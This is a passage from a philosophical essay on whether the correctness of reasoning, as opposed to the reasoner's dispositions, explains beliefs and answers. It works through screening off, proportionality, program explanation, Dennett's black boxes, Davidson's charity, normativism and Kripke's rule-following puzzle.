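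So the significance of screening off depends on where correctness would stand in the causal arrangement, and this varies with what we want explained.

The test is most useful for a single belief or act. To explain why a pupil wrote 72, correctness would have to affect the answer independently of the pupil's habit. Pupils with the same habit and the same sum would then give different answers depending on whether their reasoning was correct. If we looked for such a difference and found none, that would be good evidence against an independent effect.

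Correctness could explain why he carries in the first place only if it came at the start of a chain, as the lesson at Hill School does. Here the habit is what we are explaining, so its screening off whatever came before is no objection.

Renzo's arrival at the shop needs two causes that meet, his decision to take the express and the express running as he expected. For correctness to do the screening in the case of the three children who reach 72 by different methods, it would have to be at the point where the prongs of a fork join, but at Lake School it was on one of the prongs.

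Arrangements of this kind don't help with the boy who writes 72 because he remembers 72 Mill Lane. The thought that the units make 12 leads to his answer, as it does for a boy who works out the sum. The same diagram, with an arrow from the thought to the answer, fits both boys, so the difference must lie in what the arrow stands for.

### The triviality problem

Even for a single answer, the test is often much too easy to pass. Let D include the pupil's disposition and the sum in front of him, and let C be the fact that his procedure conforms to the rules of addition. D then settles whether C holds. If he carries, his procedure is sound, so P(C | D) = 1. It follows that P(B and C | D) = P(B | D), and therefore

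P(B | D, C) = P(B and C | D) / P(C | D) = P(B | D).

If the pupil never carries, P(C | D) = 0, and P(B | D, C) is undefined because there are no cases to compare. The derivation holds whether B is the pupil's writing 72 or his sneezing, so it can't depend on how reasoning causes answers. It also doesn't require D to make the answer certain. A pupil at Hill School who carries has a 90% chance of writing 72, and the chance is still 90% given that carrying is a sound method.

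The result changes if C is instead the truth of the answer. The 90% then rises to 100%, since a pupil whose answer to 27 + 45 is right must have written 72, so the habit no longer screens off correctness. But this doesn't show that correctness explains the answer, because for this sum "his answer was right" and "he wrote 72" describe the same event, and an event doesn't explain itself. The test gives opposite results for the two senses of correctness, and we learn nothing about causes from either result.

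The derivation also applies outside arithmetic. The motions of all the molecules in a pan of water fix its temperature, so anyone who knew the motions would learn nothing more from a thermometer. The motions therefore screen off the temperature from everything it is correlated with, including the burn a cook gets from touching the pan. But the cook was burned because the pan was hot, so a property can be screened off in this way and still explain something.

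This should especially worry those who explain answers by dispositions. On most views of the mind, a complete description of the pupil's brain would settle whether he has the habit of carrying. If so, his brain state screens off his habit from his answer, for the same trivial reason. Anyone who rejects correctness as an explanation because the habit determines it should therefore also reject the habit, since the brain state determines whether he has it.

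One could reasonably reply that temperature just is a fact about molecular motion, so there is no rival explanation to exclude. But correctness in the sense of conforming to a rule can be defended in the same way, since the soundness of carrying follows from what carrying is and how addition works. Temperature may still deserve a place in explanations even if soundness doesn't, for instance because it appears in many successful scientific laws, but that argument wouldn't rest on screening off.

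Using counterfactuals instead of probabilities doesn't settle the pupil's case, at least on the standard account of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Yablo says that x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. To apply this, we would ask what the pupil would have written if he had carried as usual but carrying hadn't been correct. Carrying could be incorrect only if arithmetic were different, which is impossible. On the standard account, every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is true, so it is true that he would still have written 72 and equally true that he would have written 62.

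Some philosophers reject this account and think that we can reason sensibly about impossible situations. Perhaps we can imagine that 27 and 45 added up to 73 while the pupil's mind stayed as it is. He would then still write 72, which makes correctness look irrelevant. But we could also imagine that his teacher would have noticed that carrying gave wrong answers and taught something else, in which case correctness looks important. The result depends entirely on what we decide to keep fixed.

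The same difficulty arises if a correct step is one that the agent ought to make. Many philosophers think that the basic truths about what people ought to believe or do could not have been different. If so, we can't ask what somebody with the same evidence and habits would have concluded if only the normative truth had been different. The counterfactual test works well where correctness depends on ordinary facts, as it does with Renzo's belief that the express would get him there in time.

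The pupil's correctness could also have been different, because he could have used an unsound method, even though carrying itself couldn't have been unsound. But he would then have had a different disposition, and the test requires us to keep the disposition fixed. It makes more sense to keep correctness fixed and see what happens when the dispositions vary.

### When correctness does the screening

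Imagine a class of thirty in which twenty pupils use ten different sound methods, two pupils to each method, and the other ten never carry. Assume for now that nobody makes slips. Twenty of the thirty write 72 for 27 + 45, so the chance that a random pupil does so is about 67%. If we learn that the pupil counts on in tens, which is one of the sound methods, the chance rises to 100%. But if we already know that the pupil's method is sound, the chance is 100% and learning which of the ten methods it is doesn't change it, so the soundness of the method screens off the particular method.

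As before, the method also screens off its soundness, so each makes the other redundant. Salmon's stricter formula requires the two to give different probabilities for the answer, so under it neither screens off the other. The probabilities therefore give no reason to prefer the explanation by dispositions. If pupils who count on make more slips than pupils who carry, the method does add information about the answer, but this is a small advantage for dispositions in a class where the methods have little in common.

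Someone may object that we already have a complete explanation of each answer, which leaves no room for another. In *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, Jaegwon Kim (1990) defends a similar claim, the principle that no event can have more than one complete *and independent* explanation, which he calls explanatory exclusion. He was reopening a debate between Norman Malcolm and Alvin Goldman about whether the same behaviour can have both a purposive and a mechanistic explanation. Kim thinks it can, provided that at least one of them is incomplete or depends on the other.

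*Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (Moore, 2016) traces the principle to Ockham's razor, the rule that we shouldn't assume more than we need. Kim argued that if a physiological event is enough to make a man climb, he would have climbed with or without the belief and desire we usually cite, so they are irrelevant. Kim at first exempted mental causes that depend on the physical cause, but by 2005 he regarded this exemption as an "empty verbal ploy". Moore likewise removes the exemption from the principle about explanations, so that it excludes even dependent explanations. On this stronger version, if connections between neurons completely explain why someone sleeps, we don't need to mention that they were tired.

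Kim's original principle doesn't exclude correctness as an explanation in our class. Whether a pupil's method is sound depends on which method it is, so the two explanations aren't independent and both can stand. Moore's stronger principle would exclude correctness, but it would also exclude the habit of carrying once we had a complete account of the pupil's neurons. Neither version therefore helps someone who wants to keep dispositions as explanations while excluding correctness. In *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, Gibb argues that the principle itself rests on an implausible view of when two explanations count as different, and proposes replacing it with a far weaker one.

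Yablo gives a more direct reason for resisting exclusion, using a pigeon called Sophie. As The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes the case, Sophie's trainers have taught her to peck at red targets and no others. They show her a scarlet one and she pecks. Scarlet is a shade of red, so the target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck. But it seems better to say she pecked because the target was red, since she would have pecked at a crimson one too.

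Yablo says that causes should be *proportional* to their effects, which means including enough to produce the effect and nothing unnecessary. He treats redness as part of scarletness, because being scarlet consists in being red and something more. A cause is then proportional if it meets two conditions:

- no part of it screens it off from the effect;
- it screens off from the effect anything of which it is itself a part.

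Scarletness fails the first condition, since Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red without being scarlet. Yablo applies the same reasoning to the mind. If I would still have winced had my pain involved slightly different neurons, then the pain screens off the exact brain state and is a better candidate for the cause of my wincing.

Carrying is a way of using a sound method, much as scarlet is a way of being red. If the pupil had used another sound method, he would still have written 72, so using a sound method seems more proportional to his answer than carrying does. Carrying is still relevant, though. Drinking hemlock is a good explanation of Socrates' death even though many other poisons would have killed him. And we need to mention carrying to explain why the pupil wrote a small 1 above the tens column.

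Yablo calls an explanation *superproportional* if it screens off every other candidate and none screens it off. He estimates how often any candidate would meet this standard, assuming that each is as likely as not to screen off any other. With two candidates, he finds a 56% chance that neither meets it, and with five, a 98% chance that none does. The figure for two should be 50%, because they can't both meet it, but the correction hardly matters for larger numbers. If we required correctness to be superproportional, we would have to require the same of dispositions, and probably neither would be.

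Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's idea of a *program explanation* makes a similar point in a way that is easier to reconcile with physics. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the flask cracks. Some particular molecules broke the glass, but if they had been elsewhere, others would have broken it. The temperature ensured that some molecules or other would do so. Pettit's *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* says that a higher-level property programs for an effect if whatever realizes it at a lower level brings about the effect, and anything else that could have realized it would have done so too. Pettit thinks this answers Kim more simply than Christian List and Peter Menzies's proposal, which treats higher-level properties as difference-makers. To make a difference in this sense, a property must program for the effect, and its absence must program for the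 effect's absence.

Using a sound method programs for 72, because whichever of the ten methods a pupil uses, it will produce that answer. But it doesn't quite make the difference, because an unsound method can also produce 72. Suppose a new pupil always carries, even when the units come to less than ten. Her method is unsound, since it gives 78 for 23 + 45, but it gives the correct answer of 72 for 27 + 45.

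This pupil also creates a difficulty for proportionality. To include her, we could say that she and the other twenty all use a method that yields 72 for 27 + 45. That explanation is as proportional to the answer as possible, but it is no better than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses the same problem for Sophie, who would also peck if somebody fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. A preference for generality seems to favour the explanation that she was shown a red target *or* fed *or* tickled *or* stimulated, which is clearly worse than the original. Yablo's solution is to trade proportionality off against naturalness, which is roughly how far a property marks a real similarity among things. So whether soundness explains the twenty answers depends partly on whether it is a real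 similarity among the ten methods or only a label for them. We have some reason to think it is a real similarity, because we can prove arithmetically that each of the ten methods gets 72 by rearranging the sum without changing its total.

Opponents of higher-level causes will say that this misses their main objection. They can grant that a brain state is too detailed to be what made the difference to the act, and still insist that it was *sufficient* for the act and so left no causal role for a mental state. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* concludes that proportionality does not help against exclusion arguments. This matters less to defenders of program explanation, who already concede that the lower-level state produces the act and claim only that citing the higher-level property adds information that a description of the lower-level process omits. But program explanation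 may have a narrower scope than its inventors hoped. Bliss and Fernandez argue in *Program explanation and higher-order properties* that it accounts for only a limited range of explanations in sciences such as psychology.

### Two black boxes

Daniel Dennett's fable *Two Black Boxes* (1992) describes people who can trace every cause and still find a regularity mysterious. The fable began as an impromptu reply to a talk by Kim, and Dennett retold it in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995).

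A long copper wire connects two boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Whenever scientists press *a*, the red light flashes, and whenever they press *b*, the green light flashes. They tap the wire and find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. If they change even one bit of a string, the amber light almost always flashes instead. Each box contains an ordinary computer with a huge program. The scientists can follow any string through box B and see why it turned on the light it did. But they can't say what all the strings that turn on the red light have in common, and they can't tell which light a new string will turn on except by working through the program.

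The builders, Al and Bo, then explain that each had spent years filling a database with truths about everything from baseball to biology and had written a program to draw further conclusions from them. Button *a* makes Al's computer pick something it "believes" and send it as an English sentence coded in bits, and button *b* makes it send a falsehood. Bo's computer translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own database. It flashes red if it "believes" the sentence, green if it "believes" the sentence is false, and amber if the string isn't a well-formed English sentence. Anyone who knows this can produce a red string by coding "Whales don't fly" and a green one by coding "New York is the capital of Spain".

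Dennett concludes that there is no hope of explaining the regularity without terms such as "true" or "believes". He accepts that some description of the red strings purely in terms of their bits must exist, but thinks it would be hopelessly complicated and explain nothing to anyone. Some philosophers in his fable say that the boxes have only "as if" beliefs. Al and Bo ask whether these philosophers would still say so if they had found the two men inside the boxes, playing the same trick. Dennett thinks this would make no important difference, since Bo's brain also works by physical steps, and some unusable physical description must cover everything Bo would mark as true.

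The fable is a convincing argument that we sometimes need a higher level of description, but it is less clear that it supports *correctness*. Dennett mentions that some of the "facts" in the databases later turned out to be false. Suppose both men had entered that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The sentence is false, but it would make the red light flash as reliably as the one about whales. Once we know that Bo's computer "believes" a sentence, learning that the sentence is true doesn't change the chance of a red flash, so belief screens off truth here. Dennett anticipates this when he considers defining red strings by what box B believes rather than by what is true. His point about higher levels still holds under that definition, since "believes" is no more a term of physics than "true" is. But explaining the flashes by what the box believes means explaining them by a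 disposition.

Truth has a better claim to explain why the two boxes *agree*. Al and Bo built their databases separately, in different computer languages, and still ended up with nearly the same contents because both were recording facts about the same world. We need the same kind of fork for the three children with different methods, with the facts as the common cause. If each man had made up his entries, we could have inferred little about the lights from the buttons. But if Bo had copied Al's made-up entries, the boxes would have agreed perfectly without any truth in them. So truth explains the agreement between these two boxes, though other boxes could agree for other reasons.

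Dennett makes the same point about speech and colour. The sounds that English speakers hear as an "r" have no simple physical property in common, and neither do the things we see as red. These examples suggest his argument is about useful patterns in general, since nobody thinks a sound is *correct* when listeners hear it as an "r".

### The domino chain

Douglas Hofstadter gives an example without beliefs in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). According to Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* (2007), a review of the book, he imagines a computer made of toppling dominoes that finds the factors of whole numbers. When it is run on the number 641, one particular domino is still standing at the end. One can explain this by the order in which the other dominoes fell, but Hofstadter thinks the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

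Suppose the chain tries each possible divisor in turn, and a successful division sends a row of dominoes falling towards the one we are watching. For 641, it is enough to try the primes up to 23, because the next prime, 29, has a square greater than 641. Each of these divisions leaves a remainder, so nothing knocks over the domino we are watching. For 642, the first division, by 2, would have succeeded and that domino would have fallen. For 643, which is also prime, many other dominoes would have fallen differently, but that one would still be standing.

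A record of the falls for 641 doesn't show what that run has in common with the run for 643, which is that both numbers are prime. The number's being prime programs for the standing domino in Pettit's sense. The example also lets us avoid a difficulty about mathematical truths. The number 641 is prime with probability 1, so this fact on its own isn't correlated with anything, and there is nothing to screen off. But the input can vary. If we choose a number from 2 to 100 at random, the probability that it is prime is 25/99, and the domino stands exactly when it is prime.

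The explanation does depend on how the chain is built. If someone had spaced two dominoes too far apart, the last one might have stayed standing for 642 as well. A complete answer to "Why is it standing?" therefore has to include both that 641 is prime and that the chain is arranged so that the last domino falls when there is a divisor. The second part describes a disposition of the chain, and it mentions divisors without evaluating anything.

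The Physics World review treats Hofstadter's argument as inescapable and criticizes him for later disowning it. Hofstadter then says that consciousness can't push matter around, because physical law is enough to determine how matter behaves. The review replies that physical laws don't push anything either, because they are predictions and explanations. That seems right. Primality can explain something about dominoes without exerting a force on them. But by the same reasoning, accepting that it explains something gives us no reason to think it is a *cause* of what any particular domino does.

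### Truth without an "ought"

There are many examples of human reasoning in which truth explains something. In one of Yablo's, he wins a prize on a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. We could instead explain the win by listing his beliefs and the facts that match them, such as that salty snacks make people thirsty. But Yablo thinks this explanation would be too specific, because he would also have won if the questions had been different, or if the facts about salt had been different and his beliefs had changed to match.

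Another of his examples, taken from Timothy Williamson, concerns a man who keeps digging in a mine because he *knows* that it contains gold. A merely true belief might not have kept him digging. If he had inferred that the mine contains gold from a false report of the exact spot, he would probably have dug there, found nothing and gone home. He seems to persist because his belief didn't rest on a mistake he was likely to discover. We can say that without saying what he ought to have believed, even though knowledge may sound more normative than truth, since many philosophers think that it requires good reasons.

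The same applies to the dominoes and the black boxes. Calling a number prime says something about its divisors, and calling a sentence true says something about the world. Neither is a claim about what anyone ought to think. So even if we accept all these explanations, they show only that truth or mathematical fact explains things, not that an "ought" does.

If Gibbard is right that correct belief is true belief, then explaining Yablo's prize by his true beliefs already explains it by something normative, but only in the sense that we can use a normative word here. Somebody who thought that people ought to believe whatever comforts them could still accept that Yablo won because his beliefs were true.

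The tests don't rule out the "ought" either. Suppose people ought to have true beliefs about snack food and no false ones. Then the contestants who believe as they ought are exactly those whose beliefs are true. If one property programs for winning, so does the other, and we can't use probabilities to separate them.

On many views, though, people ought to believe what their evidence supports, even when what it supports is false. Suppose a timetable says that a train leaves at 5.10, but it actually leaves at 5.05. Renzo reads the timetable carefully and misses the train. His brother misreads it, arrives by 5.05 and catches the train. Renzo believed what he ought to have believed on his evidence, but his brother, who caught the train, had the true belief. Truth screens off good reasoning from success here, because once we know that a traveller has a true belief about when the train leaves,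 learning that he also had good evidence for it gives us no further reason to expect him to catch that train.

The test doesn't show that good reasoning explains nothing. Because most timetables are accurate, Renzo will have more true beliefs about trains than his brother over a year and will catch more trains, so his way of forming beliefs is at the start of a chain, like the lesson at Hill School. But we can describe his way of forming beliefs by saying that he reads timetables carefully. To find out whether saying that he reasons as he *ought* adds anything, we would need to compare him with someone who has the same habits, evidence and record of true beliefs but doesn't reason as he ought. Most philosophers think no such person is possible.

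## Whether dispositions to reason can be described without norms

To compare Renzo with a man who has the same habits but doesn't reason as he ought, we would have to describe the habits without saying whether they are good. "Reads timetables carefully" nearly does this, but "carefully" sounds a little like praise, so "reads every line twice" might be safer. A full account of how Renzo is disposed to reason also has to mention his beliefs and wants, such as his belief that the train leaves at 5.10 and his wish to catch it. Some philosophers think that we cannot attribute beliefs or wants to anyone without applying standards of rationality. Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, calls their view normativism and defines it as the claim that any adequate theory of such states involves considerations of value that are not essential to the natural sciences.

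If the normativists are right, a full description of a disposition to reason already includes some correctness, so the two are not rival explanations. The disposition would still screen off that part of correctness, but only trivially, because it includes it. Concluding that the disposition explains the belief and correctness doesn't would be a mistake, like saying that a peg's square shape keeps it out of a round hole but its corners don't.

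### Davidson and the principle of charity

Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without already knowing anything about her language or beliefs. Suppose a linguist studying an unfamiliar language notices that a speaker, Mara, says "tova" whenever it rains. He would like to conclude that "tova" means that it is raining. But what Mara says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, and he knows neither. Perhaps "tova" means that it is dry and Mara is always wrong about the weather.

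The linguist cannot interpret Mara unless he assumes that she is mostly right about what is in front of her and that her beliefs mostly fit together. In assuming this, he follows the principle of charity, which is to interpret others as largely rational and largely right. He needs the principle to interpret her wants too. If Mara puts on a hat when she says "tova", he supposes that she wants to stay dry and thinks the hat will help, not that she wants to get wet and thinks hats attract rain.

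Davidson meant this as more than advice for linguists. According to *The Normativity of Intentionality*, his view rests on the principles that having a mind means having a mostly coherent network of states, and that the content of each state depends on its place in the network. If Mara thought that "tova" had nothing to do with water, clouds or wet ground, it would be hard to say that her belief was about rain. Davidson therefore spoke of an "irreducibly normative element in all attributions of attitude". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains, charity rules out that a person is mostly irrational, although several interpretations may still fit everything the person does.

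The step from the linguist to Mara is one weak point. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes Davidson as inferring the rational requirements on belief from what a successful interpreter would need. But a codebreaker may need to assume that a message is in a language he knows even when it isn't. Davidson would reply that there is nothing more to what Mara believes than what a well-placed interpreter could discover. That may be true, but it is a large claim about minds that the linguist's needs don't establish.

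It is also unclear how much rationality charity requires. *Rationality Disputes* (Rysiew 2008) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked them to rank statements about her by probability. Of undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, as did 85% of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first can't be more probable than the second. But we have no trouble understanding what these people believed about Linda.

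Rysiew points out that charity requires us to avoid attributing *inexplicable* errors, and the error about Linda is easy to explain. People seem to judge how probable it is that Linda belongs to a group by how much she resembles its typical members. Rysiew grants that attributing beliefs to people may require us to find them following some of the rules of logic and probability, but sees no reason why it should require all or even most of them.

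The philosopher Christopher Cherniak, whom Rysiew cites here, defended a requirement of this weaker kind and called it *minimal rationality*. It requires a believer to make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that would be useful to her, and to remove some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs. Nobody with a finite brain could do more than this. A hundred unrelated beliefs can be true or false in 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, and checking them for consistency at a billion combinations a second would take about forty trillion years. So if having beliefs required perfect consistency, nobody would have any.

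Normativists can accept a requirement of minimal rationality and keep part of their conclusion, since minimal rationality is still rationality. But this helps them little in the dispute about explanation, which usually concerns a particular step. The girl who writes 62 for 27 + 45 must make some sound inferences to have beliefs about numbers at all, and she does, since she knows that 7 and 5 make 12. Her next step, where she fails to carry the 1, is still unsound. The requirement also doesn't imply that a description of the habit of the boy beside her, who does carry, has to include that carrying is correct.

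### A pattern isn't yet an "ought"

Even if Mara's beliefs must roughly follow the rules of logic, it is a further claim that she *ought* to follow them. Suppose a clerk writes messages in a cipher that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, but he sometimes skips a letter by mistake. To read his messages, a reader must find the rule he mostly follows, and will describe the skipped letters as departures from it. But this doesn't show that the clerk ought to use that cipher, since his employer may have told him to stop using it.

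*Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* makes a similar point by distinguishing a norm's categorization scheme from its force-maker. A speed limit's categorization scheme, for example, sorts cars by whether they are going over 50, and its force-maker is the law, which gives drivers a reason not to. An engineer could use the same scheme to explain why some tyres wear out sooner, without caring about the law. On this view, Davidson's theory uses the categorization scheme of the norms of rationality but not their force, so it isn't normative.

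Laurier, in *What does intentional normativism require?*, thinks this kind of criticism doesn't count against normativism. He argues that a judgement can be normative because it essentially involves a normative concept, even if it has no normative force. In Mara's case, normativists need to show only that the linguist can't find the pattern in her beliefs without the concept of what she ought to think, not that she ought to think anything. The clerk's reader doesn't need that concept, because he can write down the cipher.

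The best reason for thinking that dispositions to reason can't be described without norms is that nobody can write down what rationality requires. If a woman learns that the shop shuts at five, what she should conclude depends on whether she trusts her source, whether today is a holiday and what she needs to buy, among many other things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson held that there are no strict laws for predicting and explaining mental events. John McDowell took up this idea in his 1985 paper *Functionalism and Anomalous Monism*. He held that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires make something intelligible by showing that it is, at least approximately, as it rationally ought to be, whereas other explanations do so by showing that it is an instance of how things generally happen.

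McDowell's claim goes further than Dray's, which was only that historians often give explanations of the appraising kind. If McDowell is right, someone who removes the appraisal is no longer talking about beliefs. The claim needs the word "approximately", because it would otherwise be false of the people who thought Linda was probably a feminist bank teller, and of Grüne-Yanoff's examples. But the claim is hard to test until somebody specifies how close the approximation must be.

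The argument from unwritten rules is also weaker than it seems, because a pattern that is impossible to write down need not be normative. Most people can see a family likeness among four sisters without being able to say what it consists in, and nobody thinks the sisters ought to look alike.

McDowell could reply that we extend this pattern to new cases by asking what it would make sense to think, and it often feels that way. But we can also predict what someone will think by imagining ourselves in their position and noticing what we are inclined to conclude. A chess player may foresee her opponent's blunder because she nearly made the same one last week. She uses her own dispositions as a model of his, and this method works whether or not either of them reasons well.

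### Wedgwood on concepts

In *Normativism defended*, Wedgwood (2007) argues, without relying on what interpreters need, that the principles of correctness and rationality that apply to a concept or an attitude define what it is. Having the concept then involves being disposed to conform to the most basic of these principles. This is very plausible for simple concepts. A child who accepts that the cat is black and asleep, but sees no reason to accept that the cat is asleep, hasn't yet grasped "and".

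People make mistakes even about simple things, so Wedgwood treats irrationality as a case where something prevents a rational disposition from showing itself. A vase packed in foam is still fragile though it survives a fall, and a tired man may still be disposed to draw the right conclusion when he fails to draw it. But this explanation could excuse any mistake. The girl who never carries isn't tired, and nothing interferes with her. Few people in the selection task turn over the 3, even when they are wide awake. Wedgwood could say that carrying and modus tollens aren't basic in the way that inferring "the cat is asleep" is. That seems reasonable, but we then need a way to tell which principles are basic other than by seeing which ones people follow.

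A different objection is that experts sometimes reject rules that look basic. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be a counterexample to modus ponens, and nobody concluded that he didn't understand the word "if". Normativists can reply that McGee presumably went on using modus ponens in everyday reasoning and departed from it only where his theory required him to.

Suppose that anyone who grasps "and" is disposed to infer Q from "P and Q". This describes the disposition without calling the inference correct. A normativist may ask why this rule helps to define a concept when the rules for "tonk" don't, since somebody could be trained to follow those too. The natural answer is that the rules for "and" never lead from a truth to a falsehood, while the rules for "tonk" can. This answer does bring correctness into the account of what it is to have the concept, but only in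 the sense of validity. Whether anyone *ought* to reason validly is a separate question, on which people on both sides of the dispute between Hempel and Dray could agree.

### Whether belief has norms of its own

Normativists apply this view to belief itself as well as to the concepts in it. Hoping for rain and believing that it is raining have much the same content. It is natural to say they differ because a belief ought to be true, while nothing is wrong with a hope that doesn't match the weather.

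In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) denies that belief has any special norm like this. He agrees that people often ought to have true beliefs, but thinks the reasons are always moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic. For example, doctors have a moral duty to find out what cures diseases, and Papineau wants to know when Tottenham Hotspur are playing. If someone has a false belief about the number of blades of grass on Papineau's lawn, keeps it to himself and never acts on it, Papineau thinks he has done nothing wrong. He thinks the same of John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family, but feels well, assumes he is healthy and never takes the test. John's false belief spares him some misery, and the truth would have made no practical difference to anyone.

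Many people would say that John's belief is unjustified, which sounds like a criticism. Papineau compares this to calling a chess move the best one, which doesn't imply that you ought to make it if you don't care about winning and winning would badly upset your opponent. He also asks how the supposed norm of belief would combine with other considerations. If John's error counts against him in its own right, there should be an answer to how much distress he would have to avoid to outweigh it, and it is hard to believe that there is one.

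Papineau explains the difference between beliefs and desires by biological design. A desire's function is to bring about some result, such as getting food. A belief's function is to carry information that helps select actions suited to whichever desires are active, and it has no result of its own to bring about. These functions are facts about what natural selection and similar processes favoured in the past, and they don't imply that anything ought to happen. Selection also favoured hormones that make people aggressive in competition, but Papineau doesn't think people therefore ought to be aggressive.

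Papineau argues that even if nobody counts as a believer without being guided by a norm of truth, as a normativist may insist, nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. He distinguishes a *descriptive* sense of "norm", in which a society has a norm if its members hold one another to some practice, from a *prescriptive* sense, in which the practice is one they ought to follow. He then imagines "schmelievers", who have mental states that, like beliefs, come from perception, guide action and have the function of tracking the truth, but who feel no general requirement that these states be true. A schmeliever can still go wrong by being careless about medicine, but Papineau can't see what a schmeliever who is careless about blades of grass has done wrong.

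Perhaps human beings couldn't be schmelievers, because we can't help matching our beliefs to the evidence we have. Papineau is willing to grant this but points out that we also can't help blinking when something flies towards our eyes. If you had bet a large sum that you wouldn't blink, and knew that keeping your eyes open would do no harm, blinking wouldn't be what you ought to do.

Believers may have to be sensitive to a norm of truth. If so, a complete description of how they reason would have to mention that norm, but as something that influences them and might be mistaken, the way a historian mentions William's opinion that he ought to look after his lungs.

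The weakness in Papineau's position is that it depends on explaining what beliefs are about without using norms. In his contribution to *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999), he distinguishes theories that include norms in their account of content from theories that don't. Davidson's theory is of the first kind, because it makes what someone believes depend partly on when it would be reasonable to believe it. Papineau favours *teleosemantics*, on which a belief is about rain if its biological function is to be present when it rains. He admits that he can't establish this theory in a short paper, and that his main thesis depends on some theory of this sort being right.

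### Plus and quus

The best-known argument that dispositions can't determine what someone means or believes comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Kripke defines an operation called *quus*:

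x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Suppose a boy who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and writes 125. A sceptic says that the boy has just changed what he means by "plus". Until now he meant quus, a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so to be consistent he should have written 5. All the boy's earlier answers fit this reading, including the 72 he wrote for 27 + 45. He may remember thinking "count the two heaps together", but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. The sceptic's challenge is to say what fact about the boy made it true that he meant addition.

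An obvious answer is that he was disposed to write 125, not 5, long before anyone asked him. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo 2021) sets out three objections to this answer that are usually ascribed to Kripke.

- *Mistakes.* When he is tired the boy forgets to carry and writes 115 for 68 + 57. Some peculiar function matches all his dispositions exactly, including this one. If he means whatever function his dispositions match, he means that peculiar function, and 115 isn't a mistake.
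- *Huge numbers.* There are numbers so long that he would die before he finished adding them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* emphasizes, the difficulty isn't that we don't know what he is disposed to answer. He isn't disposed to answer anything.
- *The "ought".* If he means addition, he ought to answer 125 whether or not he wants to be right. Being disposed to answer 125 doesn't imply that he ought to.

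One reply is that what the boy means depends on what he would answer in ideal conditions, with unlimited time, memory and attention. But nobody knows what he would do with a brain vastly larger than his own, and he might lose interest in arithmetic. We could define ideal conditions as those in which he would give the correct sum, but that would use addition to explain how he means addition.

Jared Warren's defence of dispositions (2020), on which Guardo concentrates, avoids giving the boy any superhuman powers. The boy has a simple disposition to give the answer for small sums. He has a complex one for 1,091 + 2,906, since he would reach 3,997 by adding 1 and 6, then 9 and 0, and so on. He has neither for two numbers with trillions of digits, but he is disposed to add the two digits in each column and anything carried, and to write down the result. Warren calls this a *composite* disposition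 to give the answer that these linked dispositions would produce. Guardo finds this approach to huge numbers promising.

To deal with mistakes, Warren restricts which dispositions count. They must be general, meaning that the boy gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of relevant situations. The answer must be stable, so that he tends to get it again when he checks. And conditions must be normal, with nothing inside or outside him interfering with how his mind works. The boy's late-night 115 fails these tests, because after a night's sleep he would check it and write 125.

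The girl who never carries is a harder case. She is wide awake, she writes 62 for 27 + 45, and she gets 62 again when she checks. By Warren's tests she seems to mean a different function by "+", one that yields 62, and so she hasn't made a mistake, though her teacher will say she has. A defender of Warren could reply that we haven't let her check properly. If we gave her a heap of 27 counters and another of 45, she would count 72 and admit that something had gone wrong. But then she has two stable dispositions, one with the pencil and one with the counters, and we have to say which determines what she means. If we choose the counters because they give the right answer, we have used correctness to pick out the disposition.

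Guardo argues that this kind of question remains even if Warren has dealt with mistakes and huge numbers. He calls this argument the Privilege Argument and develops it from remarks by Paul Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi. The boy has dispositions to answer wrongly when drunk or exhausted, just as he has dispositions to answer correctly when rested. Warren has shown at most that *if* the privileged dispositions determine what we mean, then we aren't hopelessly wrong about our own words. He hasn't shown why those dispositions determine it and the drunken ones don't. Guardo considers and rejects three possible reasons: that the privileged dispositions give the right answer, that they operate in ideal conditions, and that they operate in standard conditions.

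Guardo doesn't think he is asking for anything unusual. When neuroscientists say that our general knowledge, such as that elephants have trunks, is stored in certain areas of the neocortex, they have to say what is special about those areas, and they cite evidence from brain injuries and scans. The argument also doesn't depend on a strong "ought". When Guardo speaks of the answer the boy ought to give, he means only the answer the boy ought to give if he cares about mathematical truth, and Guardo says the challenge can be stated without any "ought". So the argument supports normativism less than it may appear to. Guardo concludes that meaning, as these theories conceive of it, isn't a real phenomenon.

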